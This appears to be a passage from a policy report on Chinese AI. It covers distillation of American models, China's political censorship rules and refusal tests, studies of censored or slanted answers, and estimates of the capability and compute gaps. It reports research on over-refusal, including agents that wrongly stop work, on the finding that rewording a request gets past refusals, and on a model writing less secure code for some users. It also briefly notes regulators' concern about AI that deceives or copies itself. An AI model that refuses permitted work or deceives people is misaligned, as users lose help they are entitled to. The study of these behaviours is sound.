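If American companies can block distillation, the effect on Chinese release dates should give some idea of how much distillation contributes. Anthropic looks for many similar prompts, sent from coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill, and shares what it finds with other developers. It has also worked on making its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes several layers of defence: training its models to protect their reasoning, checking individual requests, and finding and closing down coordinated campaigns.

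The first signs of an effect came that month. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

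Compute was also short at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of how much a teacher model contributes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4. A model that size is harder to train even with plenty of chips and access to a teacher model. The American rule on foreign data centres took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of the original delay, though a source cited by The Business Times said it could prolong it. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the effect of the compute shortage from that of reduced access to a teacher model.

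Z.ai still released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says its new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.ai can improve its models substantially even as access to American ones tightens. Moonshot's response suggests that blocks by one or two companies will also have a limited effect. A developer that loses access to Claude and GPT can distill a slightly weaker model instead, so safeguards at some American companies will only partly work as long as another leaves its model exposed.

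### Sanctions and bans

American companies have limited legal recourse against distillation. Kratsios described it as theft of proprietary technology, and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a "heist" of intellectual property. But if nobody owns a model's output, copyright offers little help. The companies have a better case under their terms of service, which forbid distillation, and under fraud law where someone opened accounts with false identities or stolen cards. Even then, a judgment would be hard to enforce against a developer whose staff and assets are in China.

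Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of K3 had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. One proposal was to ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States. A ban might reduce Moonshot's American business and therefore its incentive to distill. But K3 would keep what it had already learned, and the ban would be difficult to enforce because anyone can download and copy the model. A ban would also hurt American companies that use cheap Chinese models.

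The suspension of Fable in June showed that the US government can also use export controls to restrict access to a model, as it does with chips. A long suspension would stop Chinese developers from learning from the model, but it would also stop paying customers from using it. Anthropic prefers tighter chip controls, arguing that developers need advanced chips to exploit distillation on a large scale. Training a model like K3 does require advanced chips, but the distillation itself depends on them much less because it takes only a small part of the compute.

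### Following a teacher

A developer that relies on distillation cannot collect a model's answers until the American company has trained, tested and released it. Collection can begin soon after release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But American companies keep some of their strongest models from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the best model a Chinese developer can distill may already be behind the best one that exists.

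Distillation makes it easier to stay a few months behind the leading models than to overtake them. A company that relied heavily on a teacher model might have a very good model of its own but lack the experience to choose the next research direction, or the compute to try many and discard most. The leading Chinese developers have some of that experience. DeepSeek can train without a teacher, and Moonshot and Z.ai publish new designs that American developers can study. If they lost access to every American model, they would probably continue to improve, but more slowly, and they would need more of their own compute to replace what the teacher models had provided.

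## Political censorship

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public is legally responsible for what the chatbot writes about politics. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had long held social media companies responsible for their users' posts, and could fine or close a company that removed too little. In 2023 it applied similar rules to language models.

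### The rules since 2023

The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have been hard to obey. If a model produced forbidden content, its developer would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence, which nobody knew how to guarantee. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023 without this deadline or the draft's own schedule of fines. A provider that finds forbidden output now has to stop it promptly, correct the model and report the matter. The Interim Measures kept the political demands. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the central article, which requires models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to incite subversion or separatism, endanger national security or harm the nation's image.

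The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A company may train a model, use it internally or sell access to it abroad without passing any political test. Public services must undergo a security assessment and register with the CAC only if they could influence opinion or mobilise people, but this includes any general chatbot. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's count of 238 services registered in 2024, which brought the total to 302 by the end of that year. The censors therefore have no direct say over a training run, but they influence it because a developer who wants Chinese users later has to prepare for the assessment in advance.

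*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, was the first document to specify how well a model had to behave, which the Measures had left open. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The new standard took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same pass marks. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble registering.

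The CAC punishes violations of the Measures under laws including the Cybersecurity Law, which has provided for higher fines since an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026.

### The test

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
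| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

An answer to a risky question is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Only a few are plainly political, such as inciting subversion, undermining national unity or harming the country's image. Others include pornography, discrimination by age or gender, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy. A company's question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under socialist values, or 400 of the minimum 2,000. If the bank only met these minimums, a model could get half of the 400 wrong and still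 reach 90 percent by getting everything else right.

The refusal test is stricter, but a model that refuses every question about China would fail the assessment as a whole. The questions it should answer must include at least 20 each on the country's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs.

Because the test uses samples, the result depends partly on chance. A model that refuses 97 percent of forbidden questions overall will pass a 300-question test about 98 percent of the time, and one that refuses 93 percent will pass about 10 percent of the time. Under the 2024 document, a company could do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Three responsible managers had to sign the report, though one person could fill more than one of these roles. A company that failed an item could explain how it was addressing the failure and submit an overall result of "partially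 met". Officials also do their own checks. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment's finding that special CAC teams audited models for high rates of "appropriate responses" on politically sensitive subjects.

### From training data to the chat window

Censorship can enter a model at several stages, beginning with its data. A developer has to sample each source, which can be a single web domain, before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or unhealthy. A large news archive or encyclopedia with a small share of articles on forbidden subjects would pass, and the developer would then filter out those articles with keywords and a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. The rule also excludes pornography and gambling spam, which any developer would want to remove from Chinese web text.

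The 2024 document went further and barred training on information that China blocks online. Read literally, the ban might have excluded all of Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015. The 2025 standard does not repeat it. Both documents allow foreign data if the developer combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither sets a ratio.

No filter can remove every trace of a subject from trillions of tokens, so developers next censor the model through post-training. Annotators write or label examples of acceptable answers to sensitive questions, at least one reviewer has to approve each example, and the developer trains the model on them. The developer then tests the model on risky questions and repeats the training where the answers are poor. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to generate some of its acceptable answers.

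Even a well-trained model occasionally gives a forbidden answer, because its output is partly random and users can rephrase a question until it answers. Companies therefore add separate filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied these filters in DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's chatbot. In March 2025 they sent each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers.

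The researchers found filters on the user's question, on web search results, and on the model's answer. In every service except Baidu's, the question filter blocked the same questions almost every time. The answer filters were much less consistent. They also had to work while the model was still writing, since users don't want to wait. In some cases the model didn't refuse the question, and the company's server had sent nearly the whole answer to the user's computer before the filter replaced it with an error message.

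A filter can also return a fixed reply. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three Chinese chatbots that gave no information about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The standard reply ended with "Let's change the subject."

The last step is to cut off the user. Under the 2024 document, providers had to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit, which it has to announce.

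Censorship can come from filters around a service or from the model itself, but only censorship in the model can affect its capability. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tried to separate the two in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. DeepSeek's service returned an error or nothing for 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (about 11 percent), the model used words from the topic in its reasoning but none of them in its answer.

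That is fairly good evidence that the model still contained information about these subjects, so the suppression must have come after pre-training. The 11 percent figure is less certain because an answer that discussed the topic in other words would count as suppressed, and the comparison group had only 20 harmless topics. Later research points more directly to the model itself. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that located censorship in R1's parameters as well as in DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the censorship in its parameters.

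### How much the models withhold

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. The table gives the share of Chinese-language questions that each model refused.

| Model | Year tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
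| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% |

When DeepSeek did answer, it was also less accurate. About 22 percent of its responses were completely wrong or left out the essential facts, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

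Several comparisons suggest that regulation explains much of the difference. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at politics. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by less than the gap between the two groups, so Chinese training text cannot fully explain the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least, dated from before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu are right not to claim proof, since they could not observe how any company trained its model, and a before-and-after comparison based on one early model is weak evidence.

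Questions about censored events naturally turn up a lot of censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used a more ordinary prompt, "Tell me about" followed by a name, for 2,371 political figures from around the world. It tested 14 model versions from China, Russia, the West and Israel in up to six languages. Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers were refusals. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, while two Russian models refused very often, especially in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its usual safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other rich countries.

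Baidu's model rarely refused to answer but tended to leave information out. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model's answer left out something that at least 80 percent of the models had included, such as an accusation of a crime. This measure works poorly for China, because the models' answers agreed on such an accusation for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the models were also Western, so leaving out a fact that mainly interested Westerners could count as an omission.

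*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying only whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of the same requests set abroad. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

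The Chinese models also refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests to express an opinion against it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much complaint but removed posts that could bring people together. American models showed the same tendencies more weakly, refusing 23 percent of requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Once they compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, Liu and colleagues could not establish that Chinese models refuse political requests more than American models do overall. They also found that rewording a refused request often got an answer.

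In Chinese, the models refused less often but deflected more. About 23 percent of their Chinese answers avoided the request without openly declining it, compared with 2 percent in English. Yang and colleagues collected 21,708 responses from nine models that interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese, and had other AI models judge whether each response promoted the Chinese government's account of events. About 16 percent of the responses in Chinese did, compared with 6 percent of those in English. They found a similar shift away from refusals across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent, while the share of responses promoting the government's account rose from 4.8 to 33 percent.

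The trend matters because an answer that gives the official account suits a company better than a refusal. It avoids forbidden content without adding to the refusals on questions the model is supposed to answer. But the Qwen models in the study had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and differed in design as well as age. Human experts often disagreed about which answers promoted the official account, and the size of the gap between Chinese and other models depended heavily on which AI judged the answers. The rise within Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but it may not hold for other companies' models.

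The effect of language varies. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek gave acceptable answers to five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, judged which answers were acceptable, and ten questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Why imperfect control did not lead to bans

In 2023, developers could not reliably make powerful models avoid a subject, and they still cannot. Some people predicted that the state would ban the models for this reason, but it did not, because the CAC did not require developers to meet that standard.

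Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million questions a day and one in 10,000 is about a forbidden subject. If the model refuses 95 percent of those, it still answers 500 a day. A filter that catches 90 percent of these answers lets 50 through. If the government closed every service that gave a single forbidden answer, there would soon be no chatbots left. A pass mark allows a company to make some errors every day and still meet the standard, as long as it keeps correcting the ones it finds.

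The limit on refusing harmless questions also addresses the objection that a safe model would be useless, because a chatbot that refused too many of them to avoid mentioning the 1989 Tiananmen protests would fail the test.

Enforcement has followed the same pattern. Ablove and colleagues mention two services that authorities reportedly ordered to close in July 2023 for not meeting the legal requirements for offering generative AI. The following month, Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba received approval and opened their chatbots to the public. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC made companies change their systems but let them stay in business. According to the CAC, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their filters.

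The pass mark is probably only part of the explanation. Beijing could have set a standard that no Chinese company met, but it also wanted them to compete with OpenAI. Its tolerance was a policy choice that it could reverse, and some observers think it has already become less tolerant. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites evidence from Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, that censorship of AI was tightening.

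### The effect on capability

To measure how much censorship reduces a model's performance, a developer would train the same model twice, once under the censorship rules and once without them, and compare the results. Nobody has published such an experiment. The next best evidence comes from people who retrained a censored model to remove the censorship.

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship. Its staff listed about 300 subjects that China censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer factually. Perplexity reported that the new model, R1 1776, answered questions on these subjects freely and scored about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. This suggests that censorship had not been holding back R1's reasoning, since removing it should otherwise have raised the scores.

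The Spanish company Multiverse Computing later released a version of R1 that it said was 55 percent smaller, free of Chinese censorship and nearly as capable. Because Multiverse also compressed the model, its result is weaker evidence about censorship than Perplexity's. Both companies were promoting their own products.

These results apply only to censorship added in post-training. If DeepSeek had removed useful text before pre-training, training on 40,000 prompts could not have supplied the missing knowledge. But a filter that removes a few percent of web pages, many of them spam, is unlikely to affect mathematics or programming much, though it would have more effect on knowledge of Chinese politics and recent history.

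Removing censorship may also be harder than Perplexity's result suggests. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. Slanted answers can look complete, which makes them harder to recognise and train away than refusals.

The best evidence of harm outside politics comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. In November 2025 it reported giving R1 ordinary programming tasks with irrelevant details added. Without any political detail, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was an industrial company in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong spiritual movement, which China bans, in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

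CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to treat certain subjects negatively might have had wider effects than anyone intended, which is plausible but unproven. It did not think DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code for particular people. The effect is serious for a customer in Tibet but irrelevant to most others, since few programming requests mention such subjects. The finding also concerns a model from January 2025 and may not apply to DeepSeek's later models.

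Government tests give little sign that censorship weakens a model's general ability. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often. They also trailed in general ability, most of all in software engineering and cybersecurity. Politics hardly comes up in those fields, so something other than censorship must explain most of that gap.

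Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify political requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly classified 95 percent of requests for simple criticism as involving no attempt to organise anyone. The models had refused many of those requests in the main experiment, so they were not refusing because they mistook criticism for organising. R1 similarly discussed subjects in its reasoning that it left out of its answers. Both findings suggest that censorship mostly changes what a model will write and leaves its underlying abilities intact.

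### Computing, staff and delay

Censorship requires little computation. Running a classifier with 100 million parameters over all 33 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would take 6.6 × 10^21 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the computation used to pre-train the model. Post-training for political answers takes even less. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 examples had 2,000 tokens, training R1 on all of them would have taken about 2 × 10^19 operations, a few millionths of what pre-training took. Training censorship into a model should take a similar amount.

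Staff time is the larger expense. A company needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly, and banks of test questions, which it should update monthly. Its tests have to cover every language the service supports. It also needs annotators and reviewers during training, and enough people to monitor the service after launch. Tencent and ByteDance can use their existing social media moderation departments, but a start-up has to build one or pay somebody else to do the work. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that specialist agencies were helping companies prepare for the CAC's test.

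Approval also takes time. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed on the first attempt for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took several months. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August. The product was not ready in March, which may explain part of that delay.

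A delay of a few months is a serious setback for a company that is only a few months behind its rivals. Delays should matter less once a service has registered, because under both standards the company has to repeat its own safety assessment after an important update but does not have to register again each time. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also release new versions frequently, which makes it unlikely that every one has to wait months for permission.

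### A light tax, or a heavier one later

People who consider censorship a minor burden can point out that American companies also spend heavily on controlling their models' output. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* notes that Google had to stop Gemini from creating pictures of people after it drew Chinese soldiers of the Opium War in British redcoats, but adds that the stakes are higher for Chinese developers. Still, both need much the same methods, and a Chinese company would need filters, annotators and test questions even without political censorship. The evidence suggests that the extra burden of handling political subjects is small for a model that competes mainly in programming, mathematics and science.

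Wrong refusals may do more harm in agents than in chatbots, because an agent that wrongly stops may lose hours of work rather than a single answer. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, one step in 100 involves a Chinese person, place or institution, and the agent wrongly refuses 5 percent of those. The chance of at least one wrong refusal is then about 22 percent. An agent also reads web pages and documents that its user has not checked, so a forbidden name in a footnote could set off a filter. Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese chatbots already filter search results.

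This concern is so far mostly theoretical. Chinese agents score well on standard tests, though these tests seldom include anything a Chinese censor would object to. An agent can often work around one failed step. Companies that use an agent internally are outside the Measures, so they can run an open-weight model without the filters, although the censorship trained into the model remains. Any harm would probably appear first in research, journalism and legal work about China, and last in software development.

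The rules could also become stricter if Beijing began to fear the models themselves. TC260's 2024 document already told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider the risk that it could be used to make malware or biological weapons. The CAC wouldn't need a new system to hold back a model it considered dangerous, because providers already have to register general chatbots before opening them to the public.

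The government could also raise the political pass mark. If it allowed no failures in the 300-question refusal test, a model that refused 99 percent of forbidden questions would pass only about one time in twenty. Developers would have to make their models far more cautious, which would make it hard to stay under the limit on refusing harmless questions. They could still train the models and use them internally or abroad, but they would lose Chinese users and the income and usage data those users provide.

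## The capability gap and what explains it

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones in 2026 range from about two to eight months. Most evaluators test a Chinese model, find when an American model first scored as well, and count the months in between. The result depends on the tests, which American models are included, and the end date of the count. Many evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this is roughly the same comparison.

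### Measured lags

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters, and 52 days on 23 October, when the model became available to customers (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The 52-day lag measures how quickly Moonshot matched Fable 5.1, but the 93-day lag is a better guide to where China stood in December, and it will grow until a Chinese developer releases something better.

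Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months, or eight points. Part of the change may come from faster American progress, which can shorten the lag in months even if the gap in ability stays the same. On Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, the best score rose by 14 points a year, so eight points took about seven months. More recently, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to the 174 that *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At that speed, eight points take five months.

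Chinese models are further behind in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning, based on a test using photographs of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), finds a slightly smaller gap, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds a Chinese model from October comparable to an American one from June.

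Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a person would need. It finds that open models lag closed models by 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

The longest recent lag comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, about level with GPT-5. Its method treats models as students who sit the same exam, and assumes that a model solves a task with probability

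p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. It gives equal weight to each of five fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and to each benchmark within a field. V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds.

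In July, CAISI (2026) rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. The newest government evaluations cover only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

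| Evaluator and subject | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Open models | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
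| Epoch AI, general ability | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI found the model about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but eight months behind when it included tests that DeepSeek had not reported. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an Artificial Analysis index and estimated a gap of 2.2 months. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

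Other comparisons show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones but only four to six on the public ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. But in the British and American institutes' 41 tasks on writing attack programs, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models averaged 20 successes.

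One likely reason is that developers can tune their models on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, and some of the answers may leak into the web text used for training. The private tests may also cover harder work, such as long programming tasks, at which Chinese models are weaker. SPAR (2026) finds that developers report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, with no significant difference between the two countries. But this finding concerns how developers run a benchmark, and doesn't rule out that Chinese developers prepare more heavily for public tests.

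Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were only 6 percent behind in June. That estimate has a similar weakness, because a difference of a few points on a benchmark may reflect a small or large difference in ability.

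The gap may, however, be wider than comparisons of public models suggest, because those comparisons leave out restricted models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, warned in January that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of unreleased models, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Chinese companies also test models privately before releasing them, but they have published many of their strongest ones.

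The private tests deserve more weight as a measure of general ability because developers cannot prepare for them as directly. They suggest a lag of about six to eight months in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened that lag, but CAISI had not published a general evaluation of it by early December.

### How much compute each side has

China's deficit in compute looks much larger than a capability lag of a few months would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, according to the national shares that Bogaart and colleagues report. That comparison leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

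The gap between individual data centres is even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest data centres but has only about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146 percent in a year, according to Chi and Xu. If this figure counts sixteen-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. New capacity worldwide has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so China is roughly keeping pace. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a government target that would equal about 9.8 million H100s if it also counts sixteen-bit operations. Nvidia should make more than twice that much compute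 in 2026 alone.

### One training run and a research programme

A Chinese company can have enough chips for a large training run and still be badly short of compute. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and needs 75,000 of them to serve users. The other 25,000 could complete a run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size in about 15 days at 30 percent utilisation. If that run takes a tenth of the research compute, as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the experiments and failed attempts behind it would take another 135 days. The developer could complete two or three such programmes a year.

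If a Chinese company has 100,000 chips and uses 75,000 of them to serve users, it has 25,000 left for research. An American rival with ten times as many chips that uses half of them to serve users would have 500,000 left for research, or twenty times as many. It could try twenty ideas for every one the Chinese company tries, or test the same ideas on much larger models. The gap in research compute is twice the gap in total compute because the Chinese company uses a larger share of its chips to serve users.

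Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said the Chinese laboratories were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took the vast majority of their compute. Publishing a model's parameters eases the shortage somewhat. As Krywko (2026) explains in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, it lets other organisations run Kimi K3 on their own computers. Moonshot can then reach users it lacks the chips to serve, though it may earn nothing from them.

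### From compute to months

A simple formula turns a deficit in compute into a lag:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Here R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of each operation. Better designs and training methods raise this efficiency. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about a fifth as much compute to train as GPT-4 had in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimates, yet it scored 19 points higher on the index.

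If the leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year, then L years ago it was smaller by a factor of g^L. A follower with equally good methods and 1/R of the leader's present compute is therefore L years behind, where g^L = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula, L = log R / log g.

If, for illustration, leading developers use four times as much compute each year and better methods make each operation three times as productive each year, then g is 12. A tenfold deficit would then produce a lag of ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Raschka's figure of three months would require a deficit of only 1.9 times (12^0.25), and CAISI's figure of eight months would require one of 5.2 times.

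| Comparison | American advantage | Lag by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute received by each country since 2022 | 7 times | 9 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | 13 months |
| Research compute budgets, OpenAI against Z.ai and MiniMax | 25–35 times | 16–17 months |
| Lin's estimate for laboratories | 10–100 times | 11–22 months |

The national totals give a lag of nine months, close to CAISI's eight. The comparisons between companies or their data centres give longer lags than evaluators have measured in 2026. The result also depends on the annual growth rate, g, since a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of 17 months with fivefold growth and eight months with thirtyfold growth.

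### What could fill the difference

A Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rivals' compute would need to use it about 5.4 times as productively to trail them by three months. Published research can provide part of that gain because it spares a follower many experiments. A follower can also copy the general direction of a released model, even if its details are secret. Both save more compute on experiments than on the final training run.

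More efficient designs can supply another part, provided that American developers don't adopt them too. In Moonshot's experiments, one change to how a model's layers pass information to one another gave the same performance with 20 percent less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. To reach 5.4, a developer would need seven or eight independent improvements of that size that its rivals lacked. Moonshot publishes much of its work, so it can hardly keep such a lead for long.

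Some companies report larger gains, but not in training efficiency alone. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in December that the company's new model, M4, was 55 times as efficient overall as two months before. If that were a gain in training, it would be worth about 19 months by the formula, and MiniMax would be far ahead of everyone. The changes he described were a new use of solid-state drives and an attention method that uses only about 0.2 percent of the data. They probably help most with long texts and could free many chips from serving users, but they would not make every training operation 55 times as useful.

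Distillation fills some of the remaining difference, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can measure.

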